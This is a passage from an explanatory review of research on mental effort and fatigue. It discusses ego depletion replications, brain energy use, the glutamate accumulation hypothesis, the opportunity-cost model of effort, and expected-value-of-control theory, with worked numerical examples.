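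Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tried to answer this kind of objection in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). They asked specialists in ego depletion to propose suitable tasks, which the participating laboratories then rated. The team wrote down its predictions and methods in advance, and outside analysts tested the main hypothesis before the lead authors saw the data. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using one of two procedures.

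In 20 of the laboratories, people crossed out every "e" on a page to build a habit. On a second page, one group kept crossing out every "e", while the other had to decide whether to cross out each one based on the vowels around it. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the figures were impossible, and the researchers measured how long people persisted and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, people spent five minutes writing about a recent trip, and one group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

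The planned analysis found an effect of *d* = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The researchers also compared the hypothesis of no effect with that of a moderate effect, most likely around 0.30. The data were 4.4 times as likely under no effect. This comparison is clearer evidence against an effect of about 0.30 than against one of 0.05, which would be real but too small to matter much in practice.

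The analysis left out 30% of the participants, mostly for making too many mistakes, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but the comparison between the two hypotheses became inconclusive. The clearest sign of depletion came from the tracing task, which lasted roughly 17 minutes before people gave up. Those in the harder condition gave up about 27 seconds sooner than the others but made about as many attempts.

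Baumeister maintains that most failures occur because researchers don't manage to deplete people. In the writing procedure, people who had to avoid "a" and "n" rated the writing as far more difficult and effortful than the comparison group did (*d* = 3.09), but they did no worse on the questions that followed (*d* = 0.01). This is a problem for Baumeister's defence of the theory, because if a task that feels that much harder does not cause depletion, its proponents have to specify what does.

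Fatigue could explain the effect. Across both procedures, people in the harder condition reported only slightly more fatigue, at 3.29 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But they rated their fatigue after the second task, so some may have reported more because they had struggled with it. The effect did not depend on whether people believed that willpower is limited. One rival theory predicted that people in the harder condition would report less motivation, but they did not.

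A newer study, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), also involved many laboratories but used a more demanding first task, lasting 30 to 40 minutes. It reports effects of *d* = 0.31 to 0.35, consistent across laboratories, and data more than 700 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

| Evidence | Effect (*d*) | Chance that a random person from the self-control group does worse |
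|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | 0.62 | 67% |
| 2016 replication | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, planned analysis | 0.06 | 52% |
| Vohs and colleagues, all participants | 0.08 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

Baumeister thinks the new result settles the matter. He adds that if the earlier successes had been luck, there should have been as many chance findings in the opposite direction, and there are almost none. That would follow if journals published every result. But if researchers and journals favour findings that fit a popular theory, they will publish chance findings that support it and leave the opposite ones unpublished.

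The 2025 study is much harder to dismiss, because its result does not rely on selecting among many small experiments. Researchers disagree about what it shows, and the psychologist Inzlicht argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it shows fatigue. Most people would expect half an hour or more of demanding work to make the next task go worse. Ego depletion became famous for the stronger claim that brief, ordinary acts of self-control have this effect because they draw on a shared resource. The large studies provide little evidence that brief acts have this effect, and none of them measured a resource.

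### If money helps, was the tank empty?

Ego depletion researchers have themselves found some evidence against the idea that people run out of a mental resource when they think hard. Baumeister reports that depleted people could perform well again when his team offered them a good incentive. If an incentive restores performance, these people must still have had whatever they needed to perform.

The effect of pay is easier to explain if tired people have become less willing to work. Boredom, for example, or the growing appeal of doing something else could reduce their willingness without using up any fuel. Pay would then work by making the task worth the effort.

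Baumeister accepts that people have not used up all their willpower, and he has changed the theory to argue that they conserve what remains. He compares this to tired muscles, which can still produce full force for a reward but are even more tired afterwards. *Cognitive Reserve?* describes a 2016 review in which Baumeister and Vohs took the same position and were reluctant to say that self-control literally exhausts the brain's glucose. On this view, the taste of sugar could help because it signals that more fuel is coming, so people can safely use what is left.

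The conservation theory is coherent and explains the effects of both pay and rinsing, but it is much harder to test than the original theory. The original clearly predicts that incentives will fail once the resource runs out. Under the conservation theory, a person who is saving a hidden resource may look exactly like a person who has lost interest. To add anything to the observation that people sometimes stop trying, the theory needs to predict something that loss of interest does not.

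Baumeister's remark about muscles suggests a way to test whether such a reserve exists. If people who work harder for money are drawing on a reserve, they should do worse later. Suppose that everyone begins with 100 units of the resource and that a hard first task uses 30. Half the group then does a second task for good pay, works hard and uses another 30 units, while the other half does it for nothing and uses only 10. The paid half now has 40 units left and the unpaid half has 60. On a third task with the same pay for everyone, the conservation theory predicts that the people who were paid earlier will do worse. If no reserve exists, there is no obvious reason to expect that difference.

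Baumeister says that people in this situation were "extra depleted" afterwards. Researchers would need to rule out disappointment as the explanation, since people who have just earned good money may resent working for less. They could add two groups who do an easy version of the second task, one for the same good pay and one for nothing. If the money causes the later slump, the well-paid easy group should show it too, but if using up the reserve causes it, it should appear mainly after hard work.

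Two other tests would help show whether mental effort draws on a limited reserve. If it does, people who know that a third task is coming should hold back more on the second than people who think they are nearly finished. There should also be a point at which even a large reward no longer improves performance, because a reserve that never ran out would not limit effort.

Even if performance on the third task clearly dropped after hard work, the drop would not show what had changed in the brain. The work might have used up a fuel, or it might have left behind something that takes time to clear. Telling these apart requires measuring the brain directly.

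### The brain's energy budget

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest. Most of this energy keeps cells alive and supports activity that continues whatever the person is doing. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%. That is 5% of 20%, or about 1% of the whole body's resting energy use.

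The brain runs on about 17 watts, and concentrating adds about 0.85 watts. Over a six-hour day of mental work, that extra energy would total about 18,000 joules, or a little over four food calories, roughly the energy in two Tic Tacs.

The difference between hard and easy thinking is probably smaller still, because the 5% compares a task with rest. Jamadar and colleagues describe an experiment that scanned people's glucose use and blood flow at the same time. Activity between brain networks reorganized most when people went from rest to an easy task, and changed only a little more when the task got harder. This result concerns how the networks work together rather than total energy use, but it gives no reason to expect energy use to rise sharply from the 1-back to the 3-back.

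The brain's energy use also doesn't match how effortful a task feels. Opening one's eyes raises glucose consumption in the visual cortex but doesn't feel tiring. Processing emotions and social situations tends to use more energy than visual and spatial processing, because it involves more of the brain. Yet most people would find an hour of mental rotation puzzles harder than an hour with friends.

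Although the total is small, there could still be a local energy shortage, since the regions involved in control make up only part of the brain. Signalling in the frontal and parietal regions that support complex thought can use up to 67% more energy than signalling in sensory and motor regions. However, the brain stores almost no energy. Blood vessels deliver glucose as cells need it, and more active regions have denser networks of capillaries. A healthy brain therefore has no obvious energy reserve that a morning of hard thinking could deplete.

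### Waste instead of fuel

People get worse at hard thinking over a long day. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) note in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control…* that even professional chess players typically start to make mistakes after four or five hours that they would not make when fresh. They propose that this happens because potentially harmful substances build up in the parts of the brain that exercise control.

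A build-up of waste would differ from a fuel shortage in several ways. Sugar would not help, because the brain would need time, rest or sleep to clear the waste. Hard thinking could also use very little extra energy, since a process that burns little fuel can still produce harmful by-products. And the build-up could be confined to one region, which might explain why planning chess moves tires people in a way that looking at the board does not.

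Wiehler and colleagues focused on glutamate, the chemical that most nerve cells use to excite each other. Cells need a good supply of it inside, but too much outside can disrupt signals and, in extreme cases, damage cells. Surrounding cells normally absorb it after it is released.

The researchers had 40 people do mental tasks for about six and a quarter hours. A group of 24 did hard versions, including the 3-back and a task in which the rule for sorting letters changed 12 times in every 24 letters. The other 16 did easy versions, with the 1-back and a single rule change. Both groups experienced boredom, hunger and the passing of time, so comparing them separates out the effect of difficulty.

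After each short block, participants made four choices, each between €50 and a smaller reward that involved little or no waiting, effort or risk. Choosing the €50 meant a longer wait, 30 minutes of a harder mental task, 30 minutes of harder cycling, or a lower chance of winning a lottery. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards beforehand so that each person would start the day choosing them about half the time.

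They then modelled the choices. In outline, the chance of choosing the low-cost option was

1 / (1 + *e*^(−[*c*(*V*₁ − *V*₂) + *b*])),

where *V*₁ is the value of the low-cost option to that person, *V*₂ is the value of the other, *c* is how consistently the person picks the better one, and *b* is a general bias towards low cost. If the two options are equally good and there is no bias, the chance is 50%. A bias of 0.4 would raise it to about 60%.

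The bias grew over the day in the group doing hard tasks compared with the group doing easy ones (*p* = 0.02). People in the hard group became less willing to wait, to think hard and to cycle hard, but no less willing to gamble. Wiehler and colleagues interpret this as control becoming harder to exert, because waiting and exertion require people to override an impulse and gambling on a lottery does not. The hard group's pupils also widened less as they made these choices, which may mean they put less effort into deciding.

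The difference did not appear in other measures. Accuracy stayed above 80% in both groups and did not fall faster in the group doing the harder tasks. Reported fatigue also grew at the same rate in both groups, even though that group's choices had changed. This makes it harder to defend ego depletion using self-reported fatigue. The accuracy results also show that six hours of demanding work need not ruin performance when people are paid for correct answers, as these participants were.

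### What the glutamate measurements can show

A scanner measured chemicals three times during the day in the primary visual cortex and the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front and side of the brain that is important for control. By the last session, people in the hard group had more glutamate in the prefrontal region than people in the easy group, but the groups did not differ in the visual region.

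The gap opened mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, while in the hard group it stayed about the same. This does not fit the natural reading that hard work made glutamate accumulate. A second measurement, of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved, fitted that reading better. Movement increased in the prefrontal region of the hard group and stayed level in the easy group. Molecules move more freely outside cells than inside them, so this could mean that more glutamate was outside. It could also mean that glutamate had moved between compartments within cells, or that the balance of the two chemicals had changed.

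Wiehler and colleagues try to reconcile the two results with a simple model. At each step, the amount of glutamate *X* changes according to

*X*(next) = *X* + *a* − *kX*,

where *a* is the amount that mental work adds and *k* is the fraction that the brain clears. The level stops changing when the amounts added and cleared are equal, at *X* = *a*/*k*. Suppose the brain clears 10% an hour, hard work adds 10 units an hour and easy work adds 5. Hard work then pushes the level towards 100 and easy work towards 50.

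If everyone starts the day at 100, the hard group stays there and the easy group falls to about 77 after six hours, which resembles the glutamate levels. If everyone starts at 50, the hard group rises to about 73 and the easy group stays at 50, which resembles the measurements of movement. The same process can therefore produce either pattern, but only with different starting points. The researchers suggest that glutamate was already high in the morning because people were adjusting to the scanner and the instructions. That is plausible, but they had not predicted it, and a model that can fit both patterns after the fact gains little support from either.

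The link between the chemistry and the choices is also weak. People whose glutamate movement increased more tended to shift more towards options that required less effort or waiting, but the correlation was 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. For the amount of glutamate, the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Wiehler and colleagues point out that if the brain keeps glutamate within limits by reducing control, levels will differ little between people and the correlation should be weak. They may be right, but in that case a weak correlation isn't strong evidence for or against the theory.

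Because the researchers decided how hard each group's tasks were, the difference in choices probably comes from the difficulty of the work, provided that the groups were alike to begin with. The drift in choices also matches an earlier day-long experiment by the same laboratory, in which people who did hard tasks became more impatient for rewards and showed less activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex. But the researchers didn't change glutamate directly, so hard work could raise glutamate and also make people avoid effort, without the one causing the other. Wiehler and colleagues say that their results are only correlational, and that the brain might be responding to some other substance linked to glutamate.

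The result could also be due to chance, since the study had only 40 people. The researchers examined several chemicals and found the predicted pattern only for glutamate, and testing more chemicals makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. A larger study that specified glutamate in advance would reduce this risk. To show that glutamate is the cause, researchers would have to speed up or slow down its clearance and see whether people's choices changed. A theory of waste also has to explain why control regions would accumulate more of it than the visual cortex, which works all day too. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have an answer yet.

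If such studies confirm the theory, waste would explain why people become more averse to mental effort over a day, but they already dislike effort when they are fresh. Before the long day began, each participant in this study already liked some smaller reward for easier mental work as much as €50 for harder work. Vogel and colleagues' volunteers sometimes chose painful heat over a 20-second N-back task, which leaves very little time for anything to accumulate. The brain might predict how much waste a task will produce and make people averse to it in advance, but then people are responding to a prediction and not to the waste itself. The brain could equally be predicting something else, such as what the mind will have to give up in order to concentrate.

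## Is effort the price of what the mind could be doing instead?

A person filling in a tax form could be reading messages, planning dinner or daydreaming instead. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argue in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that the feeling of effort reflects what the person gives up by not doing these things. They offer this as an alternative to the weakly supported idea that hard thinking uses up a physical resource.

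In their model, some mental processes, especially those involved in cognitive control, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for the tax form makes them unavailable for anything else, which is an opportunity cost. The mind estimates that cost from the value of the next-best use of the same processes. The person feels the result as effort, which pushes them to withdraw control from the form and use it elsewhere. Their work on the form then gets slower or worse, even though no mental resource has run out.

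Suppose working on the form is worth 10 units a minute to someone and takes up all their capacity for control. At first, the best alternative is daydreaming, worth 3 units a minute. Then a colleague puts the person's phone on the desk, and the best alternative becomes reading messages, worth 8 units a minute.

| Situation | Value of the form | Value of the next-best use | Felt effort | Advantage of carrying on |
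|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phone | 10 | 3 (daydreaming) | 3 | 7 |
| Phone on the desk | 10 | 8 (messages) | 8 | 2 |
| Half an hour later | 7 | 8 (messages) | 8 | −1 |

The phone doesn't make the form any harder, but it raises felt effort from 3 to 8. The person keeps working at first because the form is still worth slightly more than the messages. Half an hour later, they have finished the urgent parts and the rest is worth only 7, so they pick up the phone.

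Real phones do not reliably have this effect. Thornton and colleagues reported in 2014 that having a phone nearby made people worse at a task that involved crossing out digits. Researchers who later used phones to test the opportunity-cost model could not reproduce that result. To their surprise, people who used their phones more and were more attached to them found the tasks more fun and less effortful with the phone present. A defender of the model could reply that these people knew they couldn't use the phone during the experiment, so it was not a real alternative. That may be right, but the model's predictions depend heavily on what counts as an alternative.

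### Why there is a bottleneck

It is odd that the brain can't exert more cognitive control at once, given how useful such control is. Otto and colleagues consider whether the brain could have several independent control systems. These might compete and produce disorganized behaviour, but a single system could conceivably set priorities for several others working in parallel. People don't seem to have this arrangement, since they can do two demanding things at once only after extreme amounts of practice, and then mostly when the tasks use different senses and different kinds of response.

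*Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) explains the limit by the way tasks share representations, the internal patterns that stand for things like a colour or a word. For example, a neural network that sees coloured words and can respond by speaking or pressing a key has to learn four tasks: saying the colour, saying the word, pressing a key for the colour and pressing a key for the word. If each task has its own representations, the network must learn to recognize colours twice, once for speaking and once for pressing keys. Sharing representations lets it learn colours once, and whatever it learns in one task helps with the other.

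Sharing representations causes interference when the network says the ink colour and presses the key for the word at the same time, even though the two tasks use different inputs and outputs. To press the right key, the network has to activate its representation of the word, which is also connected to speech. If the word "red" appears in green ink, this activation interferes with saying "green", as it does in the Stroop task. To be reliable, the network has to do one task at a time, and on this view the function of cognitive control is to keep the other tasks from running.

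The bottleneck may therefore be a side effect of learning efficiently. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes a basic trade-off in neural networks between learning quickly and doing several tasks at once, and notes that networks tend to develop shared representations on their own when tasks have a common structure. More neurons would not automatically remove the limit, because a larger network might share its representations too. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) adds that interference becomes more likely in deeper networks, where tasks can collide at more stages. A network could learn to keep its tasks apart, but it would learn them more slowly. (An AI agent that can be copied has another way out, since each copy can do a different task.)

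Otto and colleagues suggest that broad, shared representations are most useful when a task is new, while finer distinctions help with well-practised tasks and make it easier to switch between those tasks. This would fit the experience of learning to drive, when holding a conversation is hard at first but gets easier with practice.

They also point to two findings about what people avoid. When people choose between memory tasks, they prefer frequently updating what they hold in mind to holding the same items for longer. This makes sense if the cost grows the longer a task occupies the bottleneck. People also avoid switching between rules that apply to the same stimuli and responses, because such rules are likely to interfere with each other.

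Both findings support the idea of a bottleneck, but neither shows that people respond to the value of what they give up. Interference could make control less worthwhile simply because it causes mistakes. To test the opportunity-cost model more directly, researchers have to change the value of the alternatives while keeping the task the same.

### When time is worth more

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tried to vary how much people's time was worth. People had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many short problems as they could. Before each problem, they saw how much a correct answer would pay, from 1 to 100 cents, and this amount drifted up and down during the session. When recent pay has been high, spending longer on a problem costs more because it delays the next payment.

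Suppose a problem pays 50 cents for a correct answer, and taking an extra tenth of a second raises the chance of getting it right by three percentage points. The extra time is then worth 1.5 cents. Someone who has been earning 10 cents a second gives up only 1 cent by taking it, so the delay is worthwhile. Someone who has been earning 20 cents a second gives up 2 cents, and would earn more by answering sooner.

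The researchers estimated each person's average earnings per second with a running average:

new average = (1 − *α*)^*τ* × old average + [1 − (1 − *α*)^*τ*] × *r*/*τ*,

where *r* is the latest payment, *τ* is the number of seconds since the last update and *α* is how quickly the person adjusts. The best-fitting *α* was 0.0031, which means that a payment's influence halves about every three and three-quarter minutes.

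In one experiment, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. In another, 50 people did the Simon task, in which they pressed a left or right key depending on the colour of a circle. The circle usually appeared on the same side as the correct key, but on a quarter of the trials it appeared on the other side, and people had to resist following its position. In the last, 33 people switched between judging a square's colour and judging its pattern. In all three, people answered faster and made more mistakes when their average earnings were high.

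Otto and Daw interpret this as people putting in less effort when their time is more valuable. Hurrying alone doesn't seem to explain the result. On the difficult Simon trials, accuracy fell by more than the faster responses could account for, and in the switching task, slower answers were no more accurate.

But the changes look strange as a response to the cost of time. In the dot task, when average earnings rose by one standard deviation, people answered only about 4 milliseconds faster, and someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 72% of the time. On a 50-cent problem, the lower accuracy loses about 1.5 cents, while the time saved is worth 0.04 cents at 10 cents a second. Otto and Daw suggest that people may have a built-in tendency to speed up when rewards are plentiful, even if it loses them money. The pay for the current problem also made no significant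 difference, although anyone weighing costs and benefits should take more care over a 90-cent problem than a 10-cent one.

Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, repeated the Simon experiment with 68 people and registered their plan in advance. People again made more mistakes on the difficult trials when their average earnings were high, but the effect was small, equivalent to a fall from 75% correct to about 73%. Their speed did not change, and Spronkers and colleagues note that Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) found no change in speed either, in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control*.

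Spronkers and colleagues then calculated a second running average of how often each person had recently been right, ignoring the size of the payments. It predicted mistakes much better than the first. A rise of one standard deviation in recent accuracy corresponded to a fall from 75% to about 67% correct on the difficult trials. Once recent accuracy was included, payment size did not improve the prediction. The same pattern appeared in 120 unpaid practice trials.

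These results suggest a simpler explanation, in which people relax after a run of correct answers and concentrate harder after mistakes. That would be a sensible way to manage effort, and people could do it without estimating the value of their time. Even if this explanation were ruled out, the experiments would test the model only indirectly. The main alternative to working on one problem was working on another of the same kind, and the researchers inferred effort from speed and accuracy, whereas the model is about how effort feels.

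### Fatigue and boredom

Studies of fatigue come closer to the feeling that the model is meant to explain. *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs* (2022) tested whether people become more fatigued when their next-best alternative is more valuable. In its four experiments, 430 people repeatedly reported how tired they were and chose between a paid task and an unpaid leisure activity. Otto and colleagues include it among recent studies in which opportunity costs partly explain changes in fatigue and boredom, but they note that these studies define opportunity cost in different ways.

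In *On trading off labor and leisure*, Rom, Katzir and colleagues use the sense of missing out on a tempting alternative to explain why activities feel effortful and why people drop them. They collected 9,994 reports from daily life. Such reports can't easily show whether the sense of missing out makes work feel effortful or the other way around, since someone struggling with a dull task may start to think about the beach because the work is unpleasant. So they also ran three experiments.

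According to *Feeling the force*, a study of people's brains during a simulated workday, the model also predicts that if the reward for a task is fixed, continuing should become less and less worthwhile, and people should feel increasingly fatigued and withdraw their effort. The evidence is mixed, since the memory task in *Mental effort and discomfort* became more unpleasant over time but not more effortful.

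Exhaustion is harder to explain this way. After a day of demanding work, many people feel too tired to do even things they enjoy. If effort reflected only the value of what else the mind could be doing, finishing work should bring immediate relief, because the person is now free to do the best of those alternatives.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Possible explanations for opportunity costs of feeling too exhausted to do anything*, proposes a thought experiment to distinguish the opportunity-cost model from the idea that mental resources run out. Someone has worked for eight hours and would normally go home too exhausted to do anything. Their employer offers to let them leave three hours early the next day if they stay two more hours now. They won't be able to continue if their mental resources have run out, but they will if the opportunity-cost model is right, because staying is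 now their best option.

Many people probably would manage the extra two hours, but someone conserving a limited reserve, as in Baumeister's revised theory, might manage them too. The opportunity-cost model can explain the wasted evening by treating rest as a valuable alternative to other activities, but it must also explain why rest becomes more valuable after hard work. The work may have changed something in the brain.

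A similar difficulty arises when hard work on one task makes people worse at another, because the value of giving up the first task should stop mattering once that task is over. One of the 30 commentaries published with the model argues that explaining this carry-over requires two unlikely assumptions. The objection is now weaker for brief tasks, since large studies have found little or no carry-over from them. It still applies to longer tasks, which seem to make people less willing to do hard work later.

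### Why does the 3-back cost more than the 2-back?

The main objection to the model is that it doesn't explain why the 3-back feels more effortful than the 2-back. Someone doing either N-back task in a quiet laboratory has few alternatives, and the best one may be daydreaming. Otto and colleagues point out that a daydream is worth the same whichever task a person gives it up for. The opportunity cost, and therefore the felt effort, should be the same for both. But people rate the 3-back as more effortful and give up more money to avoid it.

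This objection assumes that the N-back rules out daydreaming completely. If people can daydream a little during an easy task and less during a hard one, the opportunity cost rises with N. According to *Feeling the force*, the 2013 model already assumed that people can divide mental capacity between tasks, and predicted that harder memory tasks would have a higher opportunity cost because they leave less room for daydreaming. Otto and colleagues add that the 2-back involves more steps than the 1-back, such as keeping track of the letters' order and suppressing misleading ones, so it takes up more of each second.

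Otto and colleagues accept that the repair could work, but argue that it leaves the theory under-constrained, because the prediction depends on exactly how one defines the opportunity cost. Suppose that daydreaming with a free mind is worth 5 units a minute, and that the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back take up 40%, 60% and 80% of a person's capacity. The cost of each level then depends on how daydreaming responds to a shortage of capacity:

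| Assumption about daydreaming | Cost of 1-back | Cost of 2-back | Cost of 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is impossible during any memory task | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Its value falls in proportion to the capacity in use | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It needs 30% of capacity, and more doesn't help | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every row is an opportunity-cost theory. People's ratings and choices fit the middle row best, but choosing that row because it fits them would not test anything. The percentages are also invented, and a real test would need to measure how much capacity each level uses without relying on how effortful it feels.

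Otto and colleagues sketch one way to do this. They trained small artificial neural networks to do the 1-back or the 2-back task while also processing random distractors. They then measured how much the distractors shifted a network's activity towards one answer or the other before the next item arrived, relative to how far apart the two answers were once it had arrived. By this measure, the 2-back network had the tighter bottleneck. Researchers could in principle calculate the same quantity from recordings of people's brain activity and check whether it predicts their effort ratings.

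However, the 2-back also required more effort in the simulations under two rival accounts, one that measures effort by how much information the network has to process and another that measures it by how much energy the network needs to move between states. All three accounts predict that effort rises with N, so another result showing that rise will not distinguish between them.

Some commentaries on the model suggest a different solution. In *Opportunity cost calculations only determine justified effort*, Gendolla and Richter argue that alternatives affect how much effort a task is worth, while its difficulty determines how much effort people put in. On this view, someone with a phone on the desk would give up sooner as the tax form got harder, but would work just as hard until then. This avoids the N-back problem, because the 3-back demands more effort than the 2-back however valuable daydreaming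 is.

In *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control*, Kool and Botvinick propose that using control has a cost of its own, regardless of what else a person could be doing. This is the most serious challenge to the model, because it explains why people avoid the 3-back even in an empty room, without having to estimate what daydreaming is worth to them. However, it does not explain where the cost comes from, which Kurzban and colleagues set out to do.

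The two views make different predictions about what happens when the alternative improves. In the middle row of the table, the 3-back costs 2 units more than the 1-back. If effort is an opportunity cost, making daydreaming twice as valuable would double the costs to 4, 6 and 8 and widen the gap to 4. If the cost of control is intrinsic, the gap should stay the same. An intrinsic cost should also remain when a person has nothing better to do, whereas an opportunity cost should disappear.

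Researchers could test the opportunity-cost model by measuring how much money people give up to avoid the 3-back while a recorded story plays in the background, gripping for half of them and dull for the rest. The model predicts that people with the gripping story will give up more. But a gripping story is also harder to ignore, so it would make the task itself more demanding. To avoid this, researchers could give everyone the same number of letters and start the story only when they finish. People might still pay to avoid the 3-back just because they expected to do it more slowly, so the pace of the letters would have to be fixed too. But then the 3-back and the easier level would delay the story equally, and the experiment would no longer test whether harder tasks leave less mental capacity for something else.

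## How does the brain decide how much effort to spend?

If using control has a cost of its own, as Kool and Botvinick propose, people have to decide how much control a task deserves. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) argue in *The Expected Value of Control* that the brain makes this decision by choosing a control signal with an identity and an intensity. In the Stroop task, the identity might be "attend to the ink colour", and the intensity is how strongly the person does so.

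The expected value of control (EVC) of a signal is

EVC(signal) = Σ *P*(outcome | signal) × *V*(outcome) − cost(signal),

where the sum covers every possible outcome, *P* is the probability of an outcome if the person uses that signal in the current situation, and *V* is how much the outcome is worth. The brain picks the signal with the highest EVC and keeps it until something changes, such as the task getting harder or a better task coming along.

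Suppose a person can use four levels of control on a task that pays a set amount for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The expected value of control (EVC) at each level is the chance of a correct answer times the payment, minus the cost of that level of control.

| Level of control | Chance of success | Cost | EVC if success pays 1 | EVC if success pays 4 | EVC if success pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
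| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.95 | 7.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 3.32 | 8.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3.31 | 8.95 |

The best choice is level 1 when the reward for success is 1, level 2 when it is 4 and level 3 when it is 10. A larger reward justifies more effort because it makes each gain in accuracy more valuable while the cost of control stays the same. Moving from level 2 to level 3 raises the chance of success by 0.06 and the cost by 0.25, so it is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds 0.25/0.06, or about 4.17. A large enough reward will always make this person use the highest level available.

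When success is worth 4, effort levels 2 and 3 are almost equally good. Someone who chose level 3 would lose only 0.01, so it is hard to tell from behaviour whether people find the best level or just get close.

The theory also explains how effort depends on difficulty. Suppose a harder task has success rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 at the four levels. If success is worth 4, the best choice rises from level 2 to level 3. If the task is impossible, every success rate is zero, so the best choice is level 0. This matches Richter and colleagues' experiment, in which cardiovascular reactivity rose with difficulty but was low when people had no chance of succeeding.

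The value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later:

*V*(outcome) = immediate reward + *γ* × (the best EVC available afterwards),

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. In the first task, suppose that success pays 1 and also lets the person try one more problem of the same kind, which is worth 0.70 at best. If *γ* is 0.9, success is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 1.63, and level 2 becomes better than level 1. A student might work harder on an exercise for the same reason, because the next one builds on it.

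People's behaviour only partly fits the prediction about stakes. Larger rewards often improve performance on tasks that require control, but in Otto and Daw's experiments the pay for the current problem made no significant difference. In *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2026), 41 people counted the words on a screen while ignoring what the words said. They answered slightly faster when a correct answer paid more, but this difference disappeared by the last of the five items in each round. Higher pay did not make them more accurate overall.

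### Does one brain region do this calculation?

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), the upper part of the anterior cingulate, estimates the expected value of control (EVC) for different control signals and chooses between them. Other regions supply information about rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex carries out the chosen signal.

If the dACC selects the intensity of control, it should be more active both when a task is harder and when more is at stake. Shenhav and colleagues cite a 2009 brain-scanning study by Kouneiher and colleagues that found both effects. They also cite evidence that the region registers costs. In a 2010 study by McGuire and Botvinick, the more a demanding task activated a person's dACC, the more that person later avoided the task.

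Scans like these can't show that the region causes anything. Better evidence comes from a study in which Sheth and colleagues gave patients a task similar to the Stroop task before and after a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the cingulate cortex. Before the operation, patients responded faster to an item with conflicting information if the previous item also had a conflict, which suggests that the earlier conflict had made them increase control. After the operation, this difference disappeared. The result suggests that people need the region to adjust control, though it doesn't show that the region weighs effort against rewards.

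*Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the value of control* (Shenhav, Cohen and Botvinick, 2016) reports that people with extensive damage to this region can lose nearly all motivation to act. Electrically stimulating it has made people feel a "willingness to persevere" through a coming challenge.

Other researchers interpret the dACC differently. Heilbronner and Hayden (2016), in *Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, divide the main theories into those that treat it as a monitor, a controller or a region that deals with economic value, and they note that all of these could be true at once. They focus on recordings from single brain cells, which often disagree with scans. In scans, the dACC reliably reacts when two possible responses conflict, but several studies of single cells in monkeys found no such reaction, and a few found modest ones. Some researchers have therefore suggested that the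 conflict signal in scans is a by-product, like the heat from a car engine. Heilbronner and Hayden propose that cells in the region link the current situation to a strategy for dealing with it.

Another theory comes from research on foraging, in which an animal must decide when to leave a patch of food and look for another. *Value, search, persistence and model updating in anterior cingulate cortex* (Kolling, Wittmann and colleagues, 2016) links the dACC to the value of the wider environment and the decision to search it. On this view, the dACC should become more active as leaving becomes more attractive. EVC theory instead predicts the most activity when staying and leaving are about equally good, because the choice is hardest then.

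The two predictions are hard to separate in ordinary foraging. As a patch runs out, leaving becomes more attractive and the choice becomes harder, up to the point where a sensible animal leaves. Shenhav and colleagues therefore included choices where leaving was clearly better. In two studies, dACC activity was highest when the options were close in value and fell when leaving became the obvious choice. They found no sign that the dACC tracked the value of leaving itself. This is a good test of the foraging theory, but it doesn't establish EVC theory, because a region that only detected conflict would also respond most to close choices. According to Shenhav and colleagues, Kolling and colleagues accept that the region may respond to difficulty, perhaps because it compares the options.

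Surprise is another possible explanation, since cells in the region respond when an outcome is better or worse than expected. Medical Xpress' *Calculated surprise leads to groundbreaking discovery in cognitive control research* (2020) lists surprise, choice difficulty and the value of control as competing explanations, each with some success. Difficult tasks with high stakes could easily produce more surprises, so experiments on effort need to control for them.

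Recent evidence hasn't settled the debate. Kukkonen and colleagues measured brain activity separately when people learned how hard and how well paid a round would be and when they prepared to do it. The anterior cingulate showed no significant response to pay or difficulty when people learned this information. During preparation, it was more active for high pay than for low pay, but only before hard rounds. This resembles a signal to increase control more than a calculation of whether a task is worthwhile. However, the preparation effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests, so it is only weak evidence for such a signal.

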